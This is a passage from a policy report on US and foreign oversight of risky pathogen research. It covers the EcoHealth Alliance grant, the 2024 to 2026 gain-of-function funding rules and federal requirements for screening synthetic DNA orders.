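GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. It also found a gap in the federal list of dangerous pathogens, which did not include the virus that causes COVID-19. Officials had left it off because listing it would have subjected hospitals and testing laboratories to inspections and reporting duties in the middle of a pandemic. The law lets HHS waive those duties for only 60 days in an emergency. HHS agreed with one of GAO's three recommendations and took no position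 on the other two.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

P3CO examined proposals before the government funded them. Once a project was funded, the agency had to rely on the grant's conditions and the researchers' reports. The best-documented test of these safeguards is a 2014 grant from NIH's infectious disease institute to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses might infect people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH therefore had no contract with the laboratory itself, and EcoHealth was responsible for monitoring the work there.

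In one set of experiments, researchers in Wuhan replaced a bat coronavirus's cell-attachment protein with versions from other bat viruses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the pause, and later P3CO, should have covered this work. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH decided that neither policy applied.

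In 2016 the institute accepted a safeguard that EcoHealth had proposed. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers would stop and tell NIH immediately. The safeguard depended on the researchers to notice the result, recognize that it met the threshold, and report it.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019 but did not reach NIH until August 2021. It described an experiment in which mice became sicker with an altered virus than with the original. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 report and that nobody at NIH had raised a concern. If that is right, NIH failed to act on information it already had.

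In January 2023, the HHS inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reported the audit alongside GAO's findings. The auditors concluded that NIH and EcoHealth had both monitored the research poorly and that NIH had missed chances to correct problems earlier. NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to apply the growth condition, and had not followed up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due. EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from Wuhan. The auditors also questioned about $89,000 of EcoHealth's spending, and found that NIH had broken its own rules in April 2020 when it cancelled the grant without a valid reason.

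NIH restored the grant in July 2020 but immediately suspended it and demanded information about Wuhan. It later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and electronic files, never received them, and ended the Wuhan part of the grant in August 2022. In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the missing report was due, it barred the organization and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Executive Order 14292 then ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China.

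### The origin of COVID-19

Nobody has settled whether the virus that causes COVID-19 reached people from an infected animal or through a research accident. Many virologists favour an animal origin, citing early cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. Others consider an accident more likely because Wuhan has a major centre for research on related viruses and nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that an accident was the likely cause, while the Democratic minority said both explanations remained plausible. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but it could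 not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared the necessary data.

NIH says that the viruses studied under the EcoHealth grant were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source, but this does not show what else the Wuhan laboratory held. NIH could not get the laboratory's notebooks when it needed them because it had not secured a reliable way to obtain them before funding the coronavirus experiments. Complete records could have helped to clear the laboratory years ago if the pandemic began with an animal, and NIH's monitoring was too slow to have given any warning if the cause was an accident.

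## The US policies of 2024 to 2026: from lists of pathogens to a funding ban

In May 2024, the month HHS suspended EcoHealth Alliance, the White House published rules to replace both P3CO and the dual-use policies. Institutions had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to write stricter ones, which they finished more than ten months late. The new policy, issued in July 2026, drops the list of pathogens and bars federal money for a whole category of experiments, but it still doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money.

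### The two categories of May 2024

The earlier policies had missed some work because the DURC rules depended on a short list of agents and P3CO on a narrow definition of an enhanced pathogen. The 2024 policy combined both reviews in one document and widened them. Category 1 replaced DURC and still used a list, but a much longer one that included everything on the federal register of dangerous pathogens. Category 2 replaced P3CO and covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. These projects also needed department-level review.

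A researcher whose project fell into either category had to notify the agency funding it, as The Dispatch explained. The agency would work out a plan with the researcher and the institution to reduce the risks, and decide whether to approve it. NIH intended to ask for the same paperwork on existing grants, with progress reports due from 6 May 2025.

According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from 2023. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who in 2014 had estimated the expected deaths from altered flu viruses, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The biosafety staff who met in Nevada that October found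 the policy less clear than he did.

### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy. In the meantime it ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended funding for all other DGOF research.

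Several experts thought the order's wording was so vague and broad that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support. NIH had to decide which of its grants the wording covered. NIH's *Implementation Update*, dated 7 May 2025, repeated the order's list of outcomes and encouraged researchers to review their own projects. On 18 June, NIH (2025) made this review compulsory. Under the notice, NIH would also stop collaborations that received no NIH money, according to a University of Maine summary.

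About 40 projects stopped, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Some of the others were antibody studies. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. That makes a sudden pandemic unlikely, but tuberculosis already kills more than a million people a year, and a strain that resisted every drug would be a serious danger. Whether a particular project could produce such a strain depends on its details.

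In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH director on behalf of 40 organizations (ASM 2025). The organizations were alarmed that NIH had suspended work long regarded as essential to public health, and warned that the country would be slower to develop treatments and tests. Press reports that summer described disagreement within NIH about which projects met the definition. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without a public account of each decision.

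The 2025 order's definition could apply to any infectious agent, whereas the 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus. NIH had to use the definition before anyone had written the detailed rules, which were due in September 2025 but did not appear until July 2026.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. It sets two tests for DGOF research. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund work that meets both tests.

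The seven outcomes closely follow the 2012 policy. They include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect different hosts, and the last is recreating an extinct agent. The 2012 outcomes applied to only 15 agents, but the new ones apply to any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials. The new version also drops an exception for work that defeats immunity or a vaccine for a good clinical or agricultural reason. Creating mirror organisms, which a later section covers, counts as making an agent more harmful. The last outcome would rule out federal money for rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, which a team led by an NIH scientist once did, as 虎嗅网 notes.

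Because so many agents are in scope, the second test has to separate dangerous work from routine biology, but its threshold is fairly low. Reviewers can also add up smaller effects in different sectors, including harm to hunting and fishing, and count the danger of releasing harmful information.

Potential DGOF research is work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may still fund it after a review, so whether an experiment can be funded depends largely on how likely the outcome is. Under the policy's definitions, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if specialists would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the threshold at which research is banned rather than reviewed.

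Suppose specialists see a 20 percent chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible. Under P3CO, a scientist might have thought this too unlikely to report. The new policy improves on this by clearly calling for at least a review if the consequences could be serious enough. But reviewers could still disagree about whether 20 percent is a substantial risk, so one could reject the experiment and another approve it.

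The policy is also unclear about benefits. Its starting position is that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition of DGOF research, reviewers are to weigh the possible benefit of a new treatment or vaccine against the harm. A strict reviewer could ban an experiment that a more lenient one would approve because it might lead to a vaccine.

The rules for work abroad are separate, and much of the research they affect has nothing to do with altering pathogens:

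| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research, anywhere | None |
| Potential DGOF research | Possible after the new federal body reviews it to make sure it is not DGOF research |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | None |
| Research that could threaten public health, safety, the economy or national security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to control it |

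The third row covers even a harmless crop study, as well as American-funded sampling of bird flu in China if the government puts China on its list of countries of concern. The EcoHealth grant shows why officials wanted a firm rule, since NIH never obtained the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. But a ban gives American officials no more information about a foreign laboratory, and it ends whatever access a grant provided.

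### One proposal, from attestation to decision

Consider again the virologist who wants to know why one strain of a livestock virus spreads faster than another.

1. *She assesses her own project.* Before applying, she must decide whether it meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. Because the altered virus might spread better than the original, she declares it potential DGOF research.
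2. *Her university reviews it.* A committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, called an institutional review entity, helps her complete an initial comparison of risks and benefits. A designated official then certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
3. *The funding agency considers it.* Officials check her answer and look for dangerous projects that other applicants have failed to declare. If they are interested in funding hers, they ask for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
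4. *The new federal body reviews it.* The independent third-party review body is a single panel for the whole government. Its members cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics. It should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable".
5. *The funding agency decides.* If it pays for the work, it writes the plan into the terms of the grant.

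The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place. For example, the virologist might compare the two natural strains without altering either. Researchers in one of P3CO's three cases similarly switched to a safer method. Her university's committee must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work seems to meet the definition of DGOF research, she must stop immediately and tell her funder within 24 hours. EcoHealth had also promised to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew too well, but only as a condition of one grant.

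Unlike P3CO's first screening, the review body is independent of the agency that wants the results. But the funding agencies set it up together and officials sit on it, so it isn't independent of the government. The policy doesn't make clear whether an agency could fund a project against the body's advice, because the recommendation is "final" but is meant to inform the agency's decision.

The body should at least be less secretive than P3CO's review group, because it must provide its members' names and publish an annual report on its recommendations. All agencies must also send it the attestations for proposals they are considering. No earlier American review of risky biology had such a wide view across the government. For emergencies and national security, agency heads can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days.

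### Audits and penalties

A researcher who declares nothing will usually avoid the review unless the funding agency notices the omission. The policy therefore lets the body randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. In these statements, researchers declare that their work falls outside the definitions. Nobody is known to have made such a check under the DURC policies or P3CO, so these audits could be the most valuable part of the new system.

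But 25 percent is a maximum, and there is no minimum. A false statement would have a one in four chance of being audited if the body had enough staff to reach that maximum, and a lower chance if it didn't. Auditors who checked only the paperwork would also be relying on the applicant's own description of the experiment.

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. This wording makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The law also rewards insiders who expose fraud, so a colleague might reveal a false attestation that no audit had found.

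The same five-year ban can apply to honest mistakes, such as a researcher's failure to "recognize and report" a dangerous result that nobody had expected. The threat of a ban will make some people more careful, but others may avoid a whole field or be slow to admit a problem. Aviation, by contrast, uses a no-blame reporting system.

### Deadlines and the position in December 2026

Counting from 20 July, the government had until 18 October to set up the review body. It had until 17 November to publish the list of entities of concern, meaning the foreign countries, institutions and people that the policy excludes.

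The policy gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions, but it tells funding agencies to issue guidance to research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. These may be different documents, but the policy does not explain how they relate. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period, as does *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

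It is unclear whether the government met these deadlines. By early December 2026 no announcement of the review body, the guidance or the list had been widely reported, but an agency could have published something without attracting attention. Any delay matters most to the researchers whose projects NIH stopped in 2025, because the suspension lasts until the guidance is out and the review body exists. NIH still listed the flagged projects as paused in September 2026. If nothing has changed since then, some laboratories have waited nearly a year and a half for a decision.

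Universities have until 16 January to set up review committees, appoint the responsible official and start annual training for researchers. Even if the guidance appeared on time, they had only 60 days to apply it.

### The case for the ban and the objections

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, presented the policy as fulfilling a promise he had made at his confirmation hearing. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called it the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, an editorial from the government's international broadcaster, gives the wider reason that scientific progress should not come at the expense of public safety or national security.

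The history of the earlier policies makes a stronger case than either statement. The DURC list missed dangerous agents, and P3CO let the agency that wanted to fund the work decide which projects to refer for review. A rule based on outcomes, with a review outside the funding agency, addresses both problems. If an experiment could start a pandemic, even a small chance of an accident may outweigh anything the researchers hope to learn.

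ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy defines its banned categories so broadly that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His proposal would make accidents less likely but do little about deliberate misuse or harmful information. FASEB's summary of the policy raises no objection.

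Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told reporters that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. That intention is hard to prove, but the effect is plausible, because vague definitions and a five-year penalty give scientists a reason to avoid any work the policy might cover. Infection Control Today (2026) also found that many scientists worried the wording would discourage research beyond the studies the government meant to target.

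Lipsitch has campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, so he is harder to dismiss as a defender of the research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He had given the 2024 policy a high grade, largely for its clarity. The new policy's wording supports his criticism, because agencies could ban or fund the same experiment depending on how they read "substantial risk". Good guidance could fix much of this, and the policy makes the agencies responsible for writing it.

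Much will depend on that guidance, for example in vaccine and drug development. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but some ordinary steps in making them resemble the listed outcomes. Scientists adapt viruses to infect mice so that they can test treatments, which changes the viruses' host range. Gryphon Scientific had judged this step critical for some coronavirus research. Scientists also study how bacteria become resistant to a new drug before doctors rely on it, which may produce a resistant strain. Such projects could still qualify for funding if the consequences would not be serious, but reviewers would have to judge that case by case.

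Disease surveillance seems less at risk, at least inside the United States. Collecting and sequencing a natural virus does not enhance it, so the ban should not apply. However, P3CO explicitly exempted surveillance and the new policy does not, so a laboratory that goes on to test how a new strain might change could need a review. Surveillance is likely to suffer more abroad, in countries where new strains often appear and where American money may no longer go.

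The system still begins with researchers judging their own work, and a written attestation will not help someone who doesn't recognize the danger. Annual training might help. The funding agency's check and the audits could also catch mistakes, if the people doing them know the field well enough to see what the applicant missed.

### Private laboratories and Reedley

The July 2026 policy bans federal funding of DGOF research but does not ban the research itself. If another funder pays for such work at a university that receives federal money, the policy only encourages the university to stop it. The policy's first footnote acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would need "additional statutory action".

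The government knew about this gap. As CITI Program notes, the 2025 order called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding, due within 180 days, by 1 November 2025. Nearly nine months later, the July 2026 policy still left the subject to an interagency working group. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the group's work as still to come in a newsletter of 17 November 2026.

A laboratory in Reedley, California, shows how little the federal government may know about private facilities. In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a working laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material. Some were labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and those that cause tuberculosis and malaria. The company running it, Prestige Biotech, sold medical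 test kits and had no licence to operate there.

Local officials spent months trying to get federal help. The CDC inspected the site in 2023 and reported no sign of pathogens on the federal register, but a House committee criticized the agency that November for not testing the samples. One freezer was labeled "Ebola", and without tests nobody could be sure what it had held. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the company with offenses related to the test kits and with making false statements to investigators.

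No federal system was designed to notice a laboratory like the one in Reedley. It had no federal grant, so it had no funding agency to review its plans and no duty to have a biosafety committee. Holding HIV, tuberculosis or malaria would not have required registration, because the federal register does not include them. A city inspector found the laboratory because of a hose, and a more careful operator might have stayed hidden for years. Nobody has shown that the laboratory was altering pathogens, so it is not an example of secret gain-of-function research.

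### The Risky Research Review Act

The best-known bill on the subject is the Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would create an independent federal agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review proposals for high-risk research before the government funds them. The board's decisions would bind the funding agencies. The bill would not have helped in Reedley, because the board would review only research proposed for federal funding.

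This would settle whether an agency could overrule its reviewers. It would also make the system more durable, since a president can replace a policy much more easily than an act of Congress. In little more than two years, universities have had to prepare for one set of rules, work under a suspension and then prepare for another set. But the board would review only research seeking federal money, so the bill would not change oversight of private laboratories.

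There is no public sign that Congress has passed the bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. A law that covered private work would need to go further and at least require laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to report their existence.

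## Synthetic DNA orders: oversight at the supplier

A laboratory that takes no federal money can avoid most reviews, but it will probably order any synthetic DNA it needs from a company, which can check the sequence and the customer before making it. Suppliers began doing these checks voluntarily in the 2000s. In November 2026 the White House published a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that meet government standards. Buyers without federal money will still be able to use suppliers that do no checks.

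### Poliovirus and the industry's response

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that it had built infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, using DNA from a commercial supplier. Until then, biosecurity had mostly meant guarding samples. A study by JCVI, a genomics research institute, pointed out that locks and inventories do little good if a skilled laboratory can make a virus without a sample.

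*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions in which private groups acted first. By the mid-2000s, these groups had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. In 2006, NSABB recommended that the government issue guidelines. The same year, a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail and received it, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

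In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Supporters of this approach argued that formal regulation would be slow to write and hard to change as the technology changed. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary guidelines for this reason, with government policies to encourage suppliers to follow them.

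### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and the supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order.

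Vaccine developers and makers of diagnostic tests often need pieces of dangerous viruses, so a match does not show bad intent. If the virologist from the earlier sections ordered a gene from a listed livestock virus, the supplier would probably send it after confirming her position and her project. The supplier should more closely question a buyer who gives a home address and no institution.

The most expensive part of screening is the employee's time. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of the price, and a company that skips it can undercut the others. Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, so that screening would attract customers.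 The government adopted that idea in 2024 and kept it in 2026.

### The rules from 2010 to 2024

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) posted a draft of its first guidance in November 2009 and received only 22 responses, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The final version recommended that suppliers check orders for sequences of at least 200 base pairs unique to pathogens and toxins on federal control lists. Like every list-based check in this field, this screening would miss a dangerous gene from an unlisted microbe.

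HHS revised the guidance in 2023. According to ASPR, the new version lowered the threshold to 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA or RNA, and covered anything that helps make a microbe harmful or a toxin poisonous, whether or not its source is on a list. Under the guidance, customers should also keep records when they pass such material to others. A lower threshold covers more orders but produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short sequences with dangerous ones.

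Both documents were advisory. The first requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework as a condition of federal life sciences funding, though suppliers attested to their own compliance.

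### Eighteen months of uncertainty

Suppliers' duties under the framework began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, strongly supported the order's aim of "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening in its advice to the White House (EBRC, 2025). But the deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework.

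In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the White House science office asking whether a replacement for the old framework existed. It was also unclear how much of the old framework still applied. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and policy, wrote that the administration had scrapped it, but the lawyer Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected a stricter standard to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to flag sequences based on what they do as well as what they resemble. The government had promised guidance on how to apply that standard but had not issued it as of 2 October.

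Such a standard is much harder to apply than a list. A supplier can automatically compare a sequence with known pathogens, but biologists do not know what many genes do, and two companies could judge the same gene differently.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

The replacement arrived 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, summarizes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It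 must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years.

The rules have changed as follows:

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advisory | Advisory | Funding condition | Funding condition |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 base pairs | 50 nucleotides | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
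| What counts as a concern | Sequences unique to listed agents | Anything that contributes to disease or toxicity, as soon as practical | Listed agents first, a wider definition from October 2026 | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Benchtop machines | Outside the guidance | Recommended checks on buyers and sequences | Rules on their sale | The machine must refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Who checks the supplier | Nobody | Nobody | The supplier itself | NIST |

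NIST's role is the largest change. It will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers by posing as a malicious customer. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. If NIST does this well, two suppliers should reach the same decision about the same sequence.

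Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so a customer who owns one may never place another DNA order. Under the policy, a new machine must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline work. Gronvall objected that this does not address the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

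The reporting rule could also address a gap in the old system, in which each supplier saw only its own customers. Verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concern they cannot resolve. An official who receives reports from several companies might notice a pattern that no single company could see. This works only for flagged orders, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, criticized the policy for leaving shorter sequences unscreened.

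The penalties resemble those of the July 2026 research policy. They include a funding ban of up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control who orders DNA and from where. Esvelt expects much of that work to fall on their biosafety officers.

The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news report. Counting from 5 November, NIST and the suppliers have until about 11 October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. No supplier can qualify without verified software, so a delay at NIST would hold up everything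 else.

### Customers without federal money

Suppose a small, privately funded company wants a gene from a dangerous virus. It can order from an approved supplier, which may screen all its customers because running two systems is inconvenient, or from a supplier that has never applied for approval. The new policy places no duty on the unapproved supplier, and federal officials might never learn of the sale.

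This was the main objection in NTI's assessment. The policy calls on agencies to encourage screening of all orders but provides no means of enforcing it. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Esvelt also noted the gap but welcomed the policy. He hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer, which would make it harder for a skilled individual acting alone to obtain dangerous sequences.

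His hope is reasonable for the large companies, many of which already screen everyone and sell heavily to universities. It is less plausible for a firm that competes on price. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a DNA company that belongs to the consortium, argues that voluntary rules fail for this reason. He calls the consortium's arrangements "largely an honor system", in which a firm that skips screening may win the order that a careful one turned away.

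Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any, so screening does not block every route to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her point limits how much protection to expect from suppliers, but it is a weak argument against making the rule universal, because the extra cost of covering private buyers is small compared with the cost of preparing hospitals.

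### Tests of suppliers

Very few people have published a test with real orders. The *Guardian* reporter's 2006 order went to one company. The most important test came from Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT, who reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped fragments of the 1918 flu virus that they should have questioned.

The fragments were harmless on their own and legal to sell, because the federal register covers the complete virus. The exercise tested suppliers at one point in time, and they may have improved since. Esvelt helped found a non-profit that offers free screening software, so he already had a view about the answer. These caveats do little to explain such a lopsided result, and many of the companies said at the time that they followed the consortium's protocol or the federal guidance.

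Another study tested screening software without placing orders. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs had missed some protein sequences redesigned by AI. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The disclosure was careful, but the episode also suggests that a supplier approved in 2027 will need testing again in 2028.

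Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second target applied only to suppliers that screen, and both targets were met, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would face an effective check about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

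A malicious buyer would look for a lax supplier, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave such a buyer unsure which companies are lax. Researchers need the planned public list of approved suppliers to know where they may buy, but the list will also reveal which companies have not qualified. The best way to resolve this conflict is to require every supplier to qualify, which needs a law.

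### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

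According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they argued that AI could weaken the "knowledge barriers" that have kept most people from making biological weapons, and asked Congress to act in its current session. The AI companies had an interest in this remedy because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes, the cost of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers. The DNA makers' signatures are therefore stronger evidence that suppliers can bear the cost, although a large supplier that already screens would also gain from a rule that raised its competitors' costs.

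The leading proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D). It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and tests that imitate an attacker, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also order a review of all the government's biosecurity powers. A separate bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would give NIST a role in setting standards.

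A later House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either chamber had passed any of these bills. Like the Risky Research Review Act, they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The merged law would cover DNA companies, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would also apply to their foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules. It would review them every two years, which would partly answer the old complaint that regulation cannot keep up with the technology. The November policy requires a review only every four years,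 and a later president could withdraw it.

California has considered its own law, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but opposes a patchwork of state rules, because companies would struggle to follow it and buyers could easily avoid it.

### Britain, the European Union and the world market

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, with the same 50-nucleotide threshold as the American guidance of 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders and check customers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, and there is no public sign that it has become law.

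A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet NIST's standards, and Hopkins notes that such economic incentives, rather than diplomacy, may lead suppliers around the world to screen orders. The incentives will work best on companies for which American sales matter. By ChinaTalk's count, about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and many of them may sell mostly at home. ChinaTalk proposed adding screening to the agenda of the American and Chinese governments' AI talks, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it and a buyer whom an American company turns away could otherwise order from another country.

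## Oversight outside the United States: an export licence, a licensing law and voluntary guidance

Most countries have no rules written for dual-use research. A few governments have controlled some of it with laws made for other purposes, and others mainly ask scientists to judge their own work. In 2012 the Netherlands used export controls to decide whether a virologist could publish a paper. Canada requires a licence for nearly every laboratory that works with human pathogens, whoever funds the research. Germany relies on local ethics committees, while Britain and China have laws on pathogens and biotechnology that cover some of this research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons in almost every country, but it has no inspectors.

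### The Dutch export licence

European Union rules on "dual-use items" cover listed goods, software and technical information with both civil and military uses. Anyone who sends a listed item outside the EU needs a licence. In 2012 the list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the information needed to produce them, and emailing a file counted as an export. The rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. According to *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government had previously required a permit to send a manuscript to an international journal.

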